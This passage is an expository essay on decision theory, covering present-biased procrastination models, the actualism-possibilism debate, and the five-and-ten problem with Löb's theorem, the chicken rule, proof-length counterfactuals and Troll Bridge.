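The two agents differ only in period two. The naive agent expects to write the report the following week at a cost of 8, which counts as 4, while the sophisticated agent knows he wouldn't write it then. They have the same costs, preferences and rule for choosing, but different models of their own future policy. Because his model is wrong, the naive agent incurs a cost of 13 instead of 5.

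An accurate self-model can also hurt an agent, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example shows. The agent has a coupon for one of four films, shown in successive weeks and worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. With β = 1 he waits for the last. With β = 1/2, a naive agent plans to do the same but gives in during the third week, because 8 now beats 13/2. A sophisticated agent foresees this. He knows that in week two, waiting would get him only the third film, which would count as 4, so he would take the film worth 5. In week one he foresees that too, and he sees the worst film because 3 now beats 5/2.

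The naive agent gets 8 and the sophisticated agent gets 3. The sophisticated agent correctly forecasts its later choices in every period, but each forecast removes a reason to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that sophisticated agents never do worse than naive ones in the long run on tasks with an immediate cost and a delayed reward. When the reward is immediate, either can do better.

Sophistication can even make a present-biased person do an unpleasant task too early. Suppose a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sports she would miss on those three days are worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net value of 10. But she halves the value of anything that comes later, including the reward for the paper, so on Saturday she would compare 18/2 − 8 = 1 with (18 − 13)/2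 = 2.5 and put it off until Sunday. On Friday she foresees this, so she compares 12/2 − 3 = 3 with 2.5 and writes the paper that night.

### A self-model that is slightly wrong

Most people are presumably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (2001), also by O'Donoghue and Rabin, covers the cases in between with a second number, β̂, which is a person's belief about her future β. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and a naive one has β̂ = 1. A *partially naive* person has a β̂ between β and 1, so she knows she'll be tempted but underestimates how much.

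A small change in β̂ can make a large difference. Take the work report again, with a true β of 1/2:

- If β̂ is 0.60, the agent correctly expects to wait in period three (8 is more than 0.60 × 13 = 7.8), so she acts in period two.
- If β̂ is 0.63, she wrongly expects to act in period three (8 is less than 8.19). She therefore puts the report off in period two, and again in period three, and pays 13.
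- If β̂ is 0.62, she makes the same mistake about period three but also expects, correctly, that she would wait in period two. From period one, waiting then seems to mean paying 8, which counts as 4, so she acts at once and pays 3.

A less accurate self-model can happen to give a better result than a more accurate one, and one that is slightly less accurate again can give the worst result of all.

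With no deadline, a partially naive person can put a task off forever. Suppose she will tolerate a three-day delay, but believes that from tomorrow she'll tolerate only two days. She then expects to do the task within three days even if she does nothing today. That is acceptable to her, so she does nothing, and the next day she reasons the same way. A sophisticated person can't do this indefinitely, because she would see that waiting meant never doing the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in any given setting a small enough error of this kind is harmless, but that for any error, however small, there is some setting in which it leads to endless delay.

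In their model, adding a better option can also stop someone from acting at all. An employee might join a retirement plan immediately if it offered a single fund, but keep putting off joining if it offered many, because she always intends to work out which is best soon.

These results assume that the person doesn't learn from her broken plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that someone who keeps missing her own deadlines may eventually notice, but doubt that people learn quickly or apply the lesson to the next task. There is some evidence that accurate forecasting is rare. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, by Hey and Lotito, reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated, although economists usually assume sophistication.

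### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have asked a similar question about what people *ought* to do when they can predict their own bad behavior. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Jackson and Pargetter (1986) developed in *Oughts, options, and actualism* from an earlier case by Holly Smith. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. The question is whether he should accept, given that he is able to write the review but won't if he accepts.

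*Possibilists* think he should accept. On their view, a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him over the rest of his life, and here that course is to accept and write. *Actualists* think he should decline, because they compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined.

The actualist evaluates agreeing to write the review as a sophisticated chooser would. But the possibilist isn't naive, since he may know that the professor won't write it. He doesn't think this affects what the professor ought to do.

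The main objection to possibilism is that someone who does the first thing it requires may bring about the worst result. This holds however high the stakes are, even if the student would kill himself after getting no offers. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write. They add that a friend may be right to advise him to decline even though he ought to accept. Fred Feldman compares this to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told: if lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to do so.

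The strongest objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations through their own vices. On the actualist view, the professor has no duty to accept only because he is the kind of person who wouldn't follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more disturbing case. A murderer could easily kill nobody, but if he doesn't kill one person now, he will kill ten later. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone now. They can answer that nine more people will die if we ignore what he would do, but it is hard to accept that he has a duty to murder when only his own will prevents him from killing nobody.

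Possibilism has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose Andy will give to charity tomorrow if he reads moral philosophy tonight, but not if he plays video games. He *could* play games tonight and still give tomorrow, so possibilists have to say he may play.

Several views lie between the two:

- **Contextualist actualism.** Jackson and Pargetter think that the answer depends on which options one is comparing. Between accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. Among longer courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing wrong: if he accepted and wrote, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, and he would have had no duty to decline. The cost is giving up the principle that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. The view also doesn't clearly tell him which "ought" to act on.
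- **Securitism.** On this view, the relevant options are those that a person can *secure*. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, define these as courses of action that she would carry out if she formed some intention she is able to form now. If a firm decision today would get the review written, the professor ought to accept. If no decision today would have that effect, he ought to decline. Critics object that this still excuses people whose vices are strong enough to defeat any present resolution.
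- **Hybridism.** Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, distinguish two moral "oughts". In the form that Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, prefers, possibilism determines which acts are right and actualism determines how to decide. The professor would be wrong to decline, but should decide to. The cost is that the practical "ought" can direct someone to do wrong now so as to prevent himself from doing something worse later.

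Securitism seems the most useful of these for planning, because it separates the parts of a self-prediction that the agent should treat as fixed from the parts it can still change. A professor who says "I won't write it" may be reporting a fact that nothing he decides today could change, or he may simply not have decided to write it.

The debate usually assumes a definite fact about what the professor would do, but a real planner, like player X in Rabinowicz's game, has only a probability. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. The professor should then accept if he is more than 60% likely to write the review. He should also ask whether he can raise that probability, for example by promising the student a draft by Friday.

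### The later self as another player

Economists usually treat the person in each period as a separate player who controls only that period's move. The later self is an opponent only in that it has different aims and will act on them. In the work report example, every self wants the report written, and they disagree only about which of them should miss a film. The present self can forecast the later self's move by solving the later self's problem, as in the backward induction above. An agent that can't make such a forecast can instead prepare for the worst that any possible later self might do.

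*Commitment* means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Its value depends on what the agent would otherwise do. In the film example, the sophisticated agent settles for a film worth 3 today. Locking the coupon to the last film would count as 6.5, so he should be willing to give up as much as 3.5 now for the lock. The naive agent would give up nothing, because he expects to see the last film anyway. He will actually see the third, which counts as 4, so the lock would have been worth 2.5 to him. With the work report, the sophisticated agent has no use for a commitment, since period two is when his first-period self wants him to write it, while the naive agent badly needs a commitment but sees no reason to make one.

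The commitments people make can reveal how they expect to choose later. In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) compares people's commitments with their later choices and treats overlooking profitable commitments as a sign of naivety.

Strotz's examples of commitment include savings clubs that pay little interest and his own decision to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people don't commit themselves more often mainly because of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what she'll want or what opportunities she'll have will give something up to keep her options open, and a commitment removes those options.

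Resolute choice seems to avoid these losses. In the coffee-break example, the sophisticated chooser gives up the first episode to prevent the second, while the resolute chooser watches one and goes back to work. McClennen argues that resolve is rational here because the person prefers watching one episode to watching none both before and after the first, so resolve makes her better off from every point of view she takes. He compares resolve to cooperation between people.

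Thoma doesn't think the comparison works. If the later self is a separate agent, it never agreed to the resolution. It is in the position of a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbor has harvested half his field unasked. That alone doesn't give the farmer a reason, from his own point of view, to return the favor. If the later self is the same agent, it has simply changed its mind, and people don't usually have to act on preferences they've given up. The argument works only if the later self is close enough to the earlier one for the resolution to count as its own, but separate enough that its new preferences don't replace the old ones.

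McClennen's argument also assumes that the person can keep the resolution. If she resolves to watch one episode and then watches two, she gets the result she liked least at the start. Before relying on a resolution, she needs to predict whether she will keep it, which is the same kind of self-prediction the sophisticated chooser makes.

Thoma suggests that resisting temptation is often rational simply because the person's underlying desires haven't changed and her passing preference misrepresents them. But sometimes the later preference is the better guide. A woman who has resolved to give birth without an epidural may ask for one during labor, and she may then be right about what she cares about. As a rule of thumb for whose judgment to trust, Strotz proposed letting people bind themselves as long as the commitment starts a couple of years after they make it, because at that distance no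 immediate pleasure distorts the choice.

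## The five-and-ten problem

The procrastinators in the last section choose badly because they will want something different later. An agent that always wants the same thing can also choose badly if it reasons about its own choice in the wrong way. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. In the *five-and-ten problem*, it takes the $5 because it has concluded that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. Since it never takes the $10, it never sees anything that would correct the mistake.

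Gary Drescher described an early, similar problem in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an outline by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Drescher's agent chooses among numbered options, each worth its own number. The agent works out that option 7 is worth 7 and then considers option 6. It knows that it always picks the best option and that one option is worth 7, so if it picked option 6, option 6 would have to be worth at least 7. But it also knows that option 6 is worth 6. The LessWrong entry *5 and 10* applies the same reasoning to an agent that optimizes for money. The agent reasons that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be more than $10, and concludes that it should take the $5.

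Drescher thought the problem arises because an agent that supposes it will make a choice it won't make has to give up some other belief. If it gives up its belief about what option 6 is worth, it infers that the option is worth at least 7, but if it gives up its belief that it always picks the best option, it can keep the value of 6. Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that the agent should intervene on the output of its own computation, which cuts the output off from the reasons behind it. This blocks the inference Drescher described, but it requires a causal model in which the agent's computation appears as a variable. Yudkowsky conceded that it would be hard to write an algorithm that finds such a model.

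The version with proofs came a little later. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) gave the first worked example, with payoffs of 5 and 10, and credited Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger. The name was already in use when Fallenstein (2013) explained which designs are vulnerable in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) found the same failure in an agent that gets its probabilities from a kind of betting market. Demski and Garrabrant used the problem as their main example of why action counterfactuals are difficult.

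### When the probability is zero

Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the money it ends up with. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then P(A = 10) = 0, so P(U = 10 | A = 10) is 0/0, which is undefined. Conditioning on any action an agent has ruled out has the same problem.

An agent can avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Spohn suggested. It then has to satisfy the rule

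P(U = 10 and A = 10) = P(U = 10 | A = 10) · P(A = 10)

But when P(A = 10) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the conditional probability is, so the rule allows any value at all.

Two agents both expect $5 from taking the $5 bill. The first is certain that it will take the $10 bill and expects $10 from it, while the second is certain that it will take the $5 bill and expects nothing from the $10 bill. Each takes the bill it expects more from, so each predicts its own action correctly and gets the payoff it expected. The second agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had, but it can't learn this from the rule above or from its own experience.

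### An agent that searches for proofs

The proof-based version is more surprising because its agent has no beliefs about its choice until it has proved something. Slepnev (2010) proposed the original design in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The world is a program that calls the agent as a subroutine and returns a payoff, and the agent can read both its own code and the world's. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the world outputs *u*", then picks the action with the highest *u* it has found.

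This works well in Newcomb's problem. The agent can easily prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes, so it one-boxes. It can also prove what it gets from each action when the world contains a differently written program that provably gives the same output as its own. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that an agent could avoid the five-and-ten problem by asking what some other program would earn in its place. But the aim was to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction, which requires the agent to reason about its own output.

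Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent. In their example, the agent A and the universe U work like this:

```
agent A:
    go through as many proofs as the time limit allows
    whenever one of them proves a sentence of the form
        "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)"
        with x greater than y (each is 0, 5 or 10):
            output 5 and stop
    when the time is up, output 10

universe U:
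    run A and output the same number
```

The agent can refer to its own code by a standard trick called quining. It takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

Part of the reason is that the arrow in "X → Y" is classical logic's *material conditional*, which is false only when X is true and Y is false. The statement is therefore true whenever X is false. This makes "A = 10 → U = 0" true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The same rule makes it true that if such an agent took the $10, Santa would appear, an example from Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

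The agent can use a vacuous truth of this kind only after proving that it won't take the $10. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, gives it a way to prove this before it has decided, even though that seems impossible.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem is about proof systems that can express ordinary arithmetic, and can therefore describe their own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable" in such a system. The theorem is that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself:

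□(□P → P) → □P

According to Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "□P → P" only for sentences P that it can already prove. If it could prove "□P → P" for every P, it could prove every sentence, including false ones. The limit is surprising, because anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true, and so might expect it to prove "□P → P" for every P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove that L's provability implies P. It can also prove that L is provable, since it can check the proof, so it can prove P. The provability of L therefore implies the provability of P. Now assume the system can prove □P → P. The system can then prove that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system can prove L. It can then prove that L is provable, and therefore P.

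*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, applies Löb's theorem to an agent that can drink coffee or kill itself. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. The agent can prove from its own code that if such a proof exists, it will kill itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it will kill itself, and so it does. The rule is easy to recognize as a bad one in this example. The five-and-ten agent has the same kind of rule, but a comparison of payoffs makes it harder to see.

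### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since *x* is greater than *y*, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true.
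5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can go through them too. It proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, since it does take the $5 and get $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. They use the more general term *spurious counterfactual* for any case, with or without proofs, in which an agent wrongly gives an action a low value and the mistake survives because it keeps the agent from taking the action. More thinking doesn't help, because the logic contains no error.

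Step 4 depends on the material conditional. With an "if" that described what would actually happen if the agent took the $10, the second half of P would be false and the argument would stop there. Steps 2 and 7 depend on how the agent searches for proofs, because it has to find a proof, not just be able to say that one exists.

### Why only low estimates survive

Fallenstein's note explains why some designs that search for proofs avoid this problem. One of them, from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, takes the first action that it proves will achieve its goal. If the goal is to get at least $7, it takes the $10. A spurious proof can't mislead it, because its choice depends only on a conditional about the action it takes. The "if" part of that conditional is true, so the conditional isn't vacuous.

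An agent that compares actions also relies on conditionals about the actions it rejects, which it never tests. This is true even of an agent that gives up a fallback option only for something provably better, though this may seem a more realistic design than one that looks for the best option of all. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can "prove" that taking it pays $1, and so take the $5. The conditional "if I take the $10, I get $1" is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant's program has this form.

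*5 and 10* gives a second version of the problem, which mistakenly has the agent act on a proof that an action is good. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, that "A = 5" is therefore false, and that taking the $5 therefore implies any payoff it likes, such as $1,000. So it takes the $5. But then "A = 5 → U = 1,000" has a true "if" part and a false "then" part, so the system has proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The problem can arise with a proof that an action is bad, because the agent then avoids the action and the "if" part stays false.

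### Does the agent find the spurious proof first?

The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2, arguing that the agent won't necessarily act on P just because P is provable. It might first find a proof that the $5 brings nothing and the $10 brings $10, stop searching, and take the $10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. The post grants that the argument works for an agent that ignores every proof except a proof of P, but considers this case uninteresting because the designer has in effect built the agent to take the $5 or run forever.

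Neither half of this objection applies to Demski and Garrabrant's program. The order in which it finds proofs makes no difference, because it keeps searching after finding a proof with *y* greater than *x*, and returns 5 if it finds any proof with *x* greater than *y*. It also always stops, because it returns 10 when its time is up. But Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by treating the two bills differently, and the objection is a good one against agents that treat them alike.

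Benson-Tilsen had already put an asterisk on the steps in question, where his derivation goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it". He notes that these steps can't always be valid, because otherwise the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and the system would contradict itself. They are valid only if the agent knows enough about its own search order.

He then works out what happens when the agent can ask an oracle whether any given statement is provable. For each bill it goes through a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one it can prove. His theorem gives these results for the two bills:

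| First payoff it tries for the $5 | First payoff it tries for the $10 | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 0 | 10 | $10 |

In the last row, the agent also proves the spurious claim that taking the $5 would give it nothing. This does no harm, because the $5 is the worse choice anyway.

Trying the shortest proofs first avoids the trouble in this simple universe, where it takes very little to show that each bill pays its face value. Slepnev's 2012 example shows how this method can fail elsewhere. Suppose the universe runs a long and complicated calculation before paying out the $10. A legitimate proof has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because it doesn't depend on working out what taking the $10 does. The spurious proof may then be much shorter.

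A respondent to the objection in the same discussion concedes that the breakdown isn't inevitable, and treats the five-and-ten problem as a test to run on any decision algorithm. This seems right, because the derivation is valid for the program it describes, while the result for other programs depends on details that a designer might easily have thought unimportant. One repair, the "chicken rule", makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take.

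### Limits on the length of proofs

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. If the shortest proof of P were longer than the agent's limit, step 2 would fail.

In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem that covers this case. Let Aₖ be the agent that checks every proof of up to *k* characters, let Pₖ be the sentence P about that agent, and let □ₖ mean "provable in at most *k* characters". Roughly, Critch's result is that if the system can prove

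□ₖPₖ → Pₖ for every *k*

then there is some size beyond which it can prove Pₖ for every *k*.

Steps 1 to 5 establish the first statement, since Aₖ will find any proof of at most *k* characters. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every large *k*. Proving Pₖ for a particular *k* takes that proof plus enough characters to write *k* down, and the number of digits in *k* grows far more slowly than *k* does. So for large enough *k*, the proof of Pₖ fits within the *k*-character limit, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

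An agent with a very small search limit finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, so this agent does worse when it can search longer. Slepnev's original agent instead collects all the proofs it can find and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Once its limit is large enough to reach the non-spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $10, it takes the $10.

### Slight doubt about the hardware

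No machine can be certain that its hardware will run its program correctly, so every action has some probability above zero. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't solve the problem.

One problem is that the spurious argument can still succeed within the part of the agent's beliefs where everything works as expected. Say the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and has a spurious proof that in this case taking the $10 yields nothing. Even if it values both bills correctly in the other 5%, it values the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the $5 at 5, so it takes the $5.

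The other reason is that a well-defined conditional probability can still be the wrong thing to use, as with the agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits.

With the two bills, suppose the agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has hit it, which has a chance of one in a million, and suppose the damage costs it $20. Then

P(damaged | A = 10) = 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1

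and the $10 seems to be worth 10 − 20 = −10. The agent takes the $5. Its probabilities are all accurate, since an agent like this really is damaged whenever it takes the $10. But taking the $10 doesn't cause the damage, and the agent would be fine if it simply decided to take it. Forcing the agent to try each action now and then (epsilon-exploration) would give it better evidence, though with difficulties of its own.

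Uncertainty about logic may not help either. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes an agent that uses a function to assign probabilities to statements. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The function assigns 99% to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true. Checking whether the function is confident in false statements would not reveal the problem.

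### What the problem is meant to show

People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows that she will take it may believe something strange about the alternative, such as that she would take the $5 only if she were blind. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this does her no harm, because she still thinks the $5 is worse. A formal agent can believe something equally absurd about the $10 and be unable to correct it by reasoning.

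"Embedded Agency" doesn't predict that real machines will take the smaller bill, and it explicitly declines to link this puzzle to particular failures of future AI systems. It treats the puzzle as interesting because the right answer is so obvious from outside. Anyone who describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine replacing that agent with a different one. The agent itself, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, and nobody has given it a general rule for making that division from within.

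Some readers think this exaggerates a technical mistake. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem comes from substituting the logical "if" for the counterfactual "if", and that it shouldn't surprise anyone when the substitute fails. That is a fair account of the proof-based version, but it doesn't cover the agent that conditions on an action of probability zero or the one that worries about cosmic rays, because neither uses a material conditional. Replacing the logical "if" also requires saying what the counterfactual one is, which brings back Drescher's question of which beliefs an agent should keep when it supposes that it will do something it won't.

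## Stopping an agent from proving what it will do

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong once it can prove that it won't take the $10. The earliest repair is the *chicken rule*, which requires the agent to immediately take any action it can prove it won't take. This ensures that the agent never finds such a proof. Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, and he and Slepnev built an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

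### How the rule works

The agent A and the universe U are again programs, and A can read the code of both. A also has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a proof system S can prove a given statement. No real computer could do this for every statement, but with an oracle the agent needs no time limit on its search. It then does the following:

1. For each action *a*, ask whether S proves "A ≠ *a*". If it does for some action, take that action and stop.
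2. For each action *a*, find a payoff *u* such that S proves "A = *a* → U = *u*". If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

If S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to act on the reckless-looking first step. If S proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false. S also can't prove that the agent will take the $5, because it could then prove that the agent won't take the $10. So although the agent's code completely determines its action, S can't prove which action that is.

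This removes the five-and-ten error:

- S can prove "A = 5 → U = 5" and "A = 10 → U = 10" from the universe's code, without looking at the agent.
- Suppose S also proved the spurious "A = 10 → U = 0". Taking the $10 would then yield both 10 and 0, which is impossible, so S could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10.
- The agent would respond by taking the $10, and S would have proved something false.
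- So if S is sound, it proves only the correct payoff for each bill, and the agent takes the $10.

With the rule, a proof of the spurious sentence would make the sentence false instead of true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

The agent also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Someone who trusts S can prove this, but S can't, because the proof relies on S being sound, which S can't prove. The agent still has no way to handle actions with no provable payoff, which are common in games between players with different payoffs.

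### Playing chicken without the rule

Some later designs get the same protection without a separate rule. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it uses an oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic (PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) proves that some action leads to it. The agent takes the first action with such a proof. This is *proof-based* decision theory, also called *modal* decision theory after the modal logic of the provability symbol □.

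In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3. It finds none, because its twin always makes the same choice. It then looks for a way to get 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

The order of the search serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take action *a*. Then "if the agent takes *a*, it gets the best outcome" would be vacuously true and provable, so the agent would find it in the first round. Either it would take *a*, which contradicts the proof, or it would already have found another action that leads to the best outcome. In the second case, it would take that action and get the best outcome, so the spurious proof would do no harm.

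The choice Benson-Tilsen's agents make depends on the order in which they test payoffs. He proved that only an order starting with the highest possible payoff guarantees the best result, whatever payoffs the actions turn out to have.

The guarantee holds only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that this program never outputs Med, so it also proves that outputting Med would yield 3. If the method checks Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein call this failure troubling and offer the design as a definition of a good choice rather than something to run. The definition also has trouble with random environments, where there may be no proof that an action leads to a particular outcome.

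### Complaints about the rule

Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule unappealing even though he shows that something like it is unavoidable for these agents. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious version for an agent with probabilities is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal one.

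Another complaint is that the rule controls only what the agent itself can prove. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. An observer with its brain scans can show that it is about to choose the 5, but the rule doesn't help the observer work out what choosing the 10 would have led to.

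The chicken rule also affects how the agent reasons about the action it doesn't take. The agent's code lets it take the $5 only if S has proved that it won't, in which case S has proved something false. So to imagine taking the $5, the agent has to imagine that its own logic is unsound. This is harmless when a bill pays the same amount either way, but not when the payoff depends on whether the logic is sound.

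### Choosing the shorter proof

Another approach is to let the agent find spurious proofs and recognize them by their length. A real consequence of an action should follow fairly directly from how the world works, while a spurious one is derived indirectly, from the fact that the agent won't take the action, so its proof should be longer. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested such a test, and Slepnev replied that he could defeat it by altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others.

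Scott Garrabrant later put forward a more cautious version at a MIRI workshop. He conjectured that if "X → Y" has a much shorter proof than "X → not Y", then Y is what would really happen if X were true. He left "much shorter" and "really" undefined. Sam Eisenstat soon refuted the conjecture, and he gave a simplified version of his argument in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses these two programs:

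```
universe U:
    if A outputs 1:
        pay 10 if PA is consistent, and 0 if it is not
    otherwise:
        pay 5

agent A:
    if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10":
        output 1
    otherwise:
        output 2
```

A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

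Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so it seems obvious that action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that action 1 would pay 0. To see why, assume that A = 1 and U is not 0, and reason within PA:

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. The agent output 1, so its search must have succeeded. PA therefore proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
3. PA can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves "A = 1".
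4. PA therefore proves that U = 10. Since it is consistent, it doesn't also prove "A = 1 → U = 0".
5. So PA doesn't refute the assumption that A = 1 and U is not 0. In other words, PA plus this assumption is consistent.

PA plus the assumption now proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves "A = 1 → U = 0".

PA doesn't prove the opposite, that action 1 would yield something other than 0, because it can't rule out the case where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search trivially succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Only one of the two conditionals has a proof, so by the conjecture the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. The conjecture also implies that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Neither conclusion is believable. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, when it could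 have had 10.

Eisenstat blames the second step, which goes backward from the action to the proof search that causes it. The inference is valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 doesn't mean to change anything that came before the action. Intervening on a causal model avoids this backward reasoning, but Eisenstat points out that nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts, where it's unclear which links an intervention would cut.

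The conjecture still fails if the agent's search is limited. PA can then prove "A = 1 → U = 10" by tracing the agent's computation to its output of 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true. But that proof must be longer than the agent's limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and output 1. The proof of "A = 1 → U = 0" stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

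*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried adding the consistency of PA as an axiom before comparing proof lengths. In Eisenstat's example, the correct answer of 10 then has a short proof from the universe's code, while the proof of the wrong answer is longer because it goes through Gödel's theorem. According to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length to define what happens in impossible worlds, within a system that assigns generalized probabilities to statements.

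### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also devised a problem in which the same backward reasoning defeats a broader range of agents. Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth +10. A troll under the bridge blows it up, for −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. For an agent that relies on proofs, "a bad reason" means that its logic is inconsistent:

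| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for every payoff that PA proves for each action, takes the action with the highest one, and stays if it finds no reason to cross. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing, such as +10.
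3. With two different payoffs for crossing, PA can prove that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also check that the agent's search found the better payoff, so it can prove that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent finds this proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays. If PA is consistent, it could have crossed safely.

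The agent in *Troll Bridge* seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when at most it should be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The paper doesn't fault the decision to stay, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Demski compares this to the smoking gene problem, with a fault in the agent's logic in place of the gene. The fault would cause both the crossing and the explosion, and the agent treats crossing as evidence of the fault. But the smoker's belief comes from a known correlation, while the agent's comes from an argument about what it would do if it accepted the argument's conclusion.

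### An agent that should be able to take the risk

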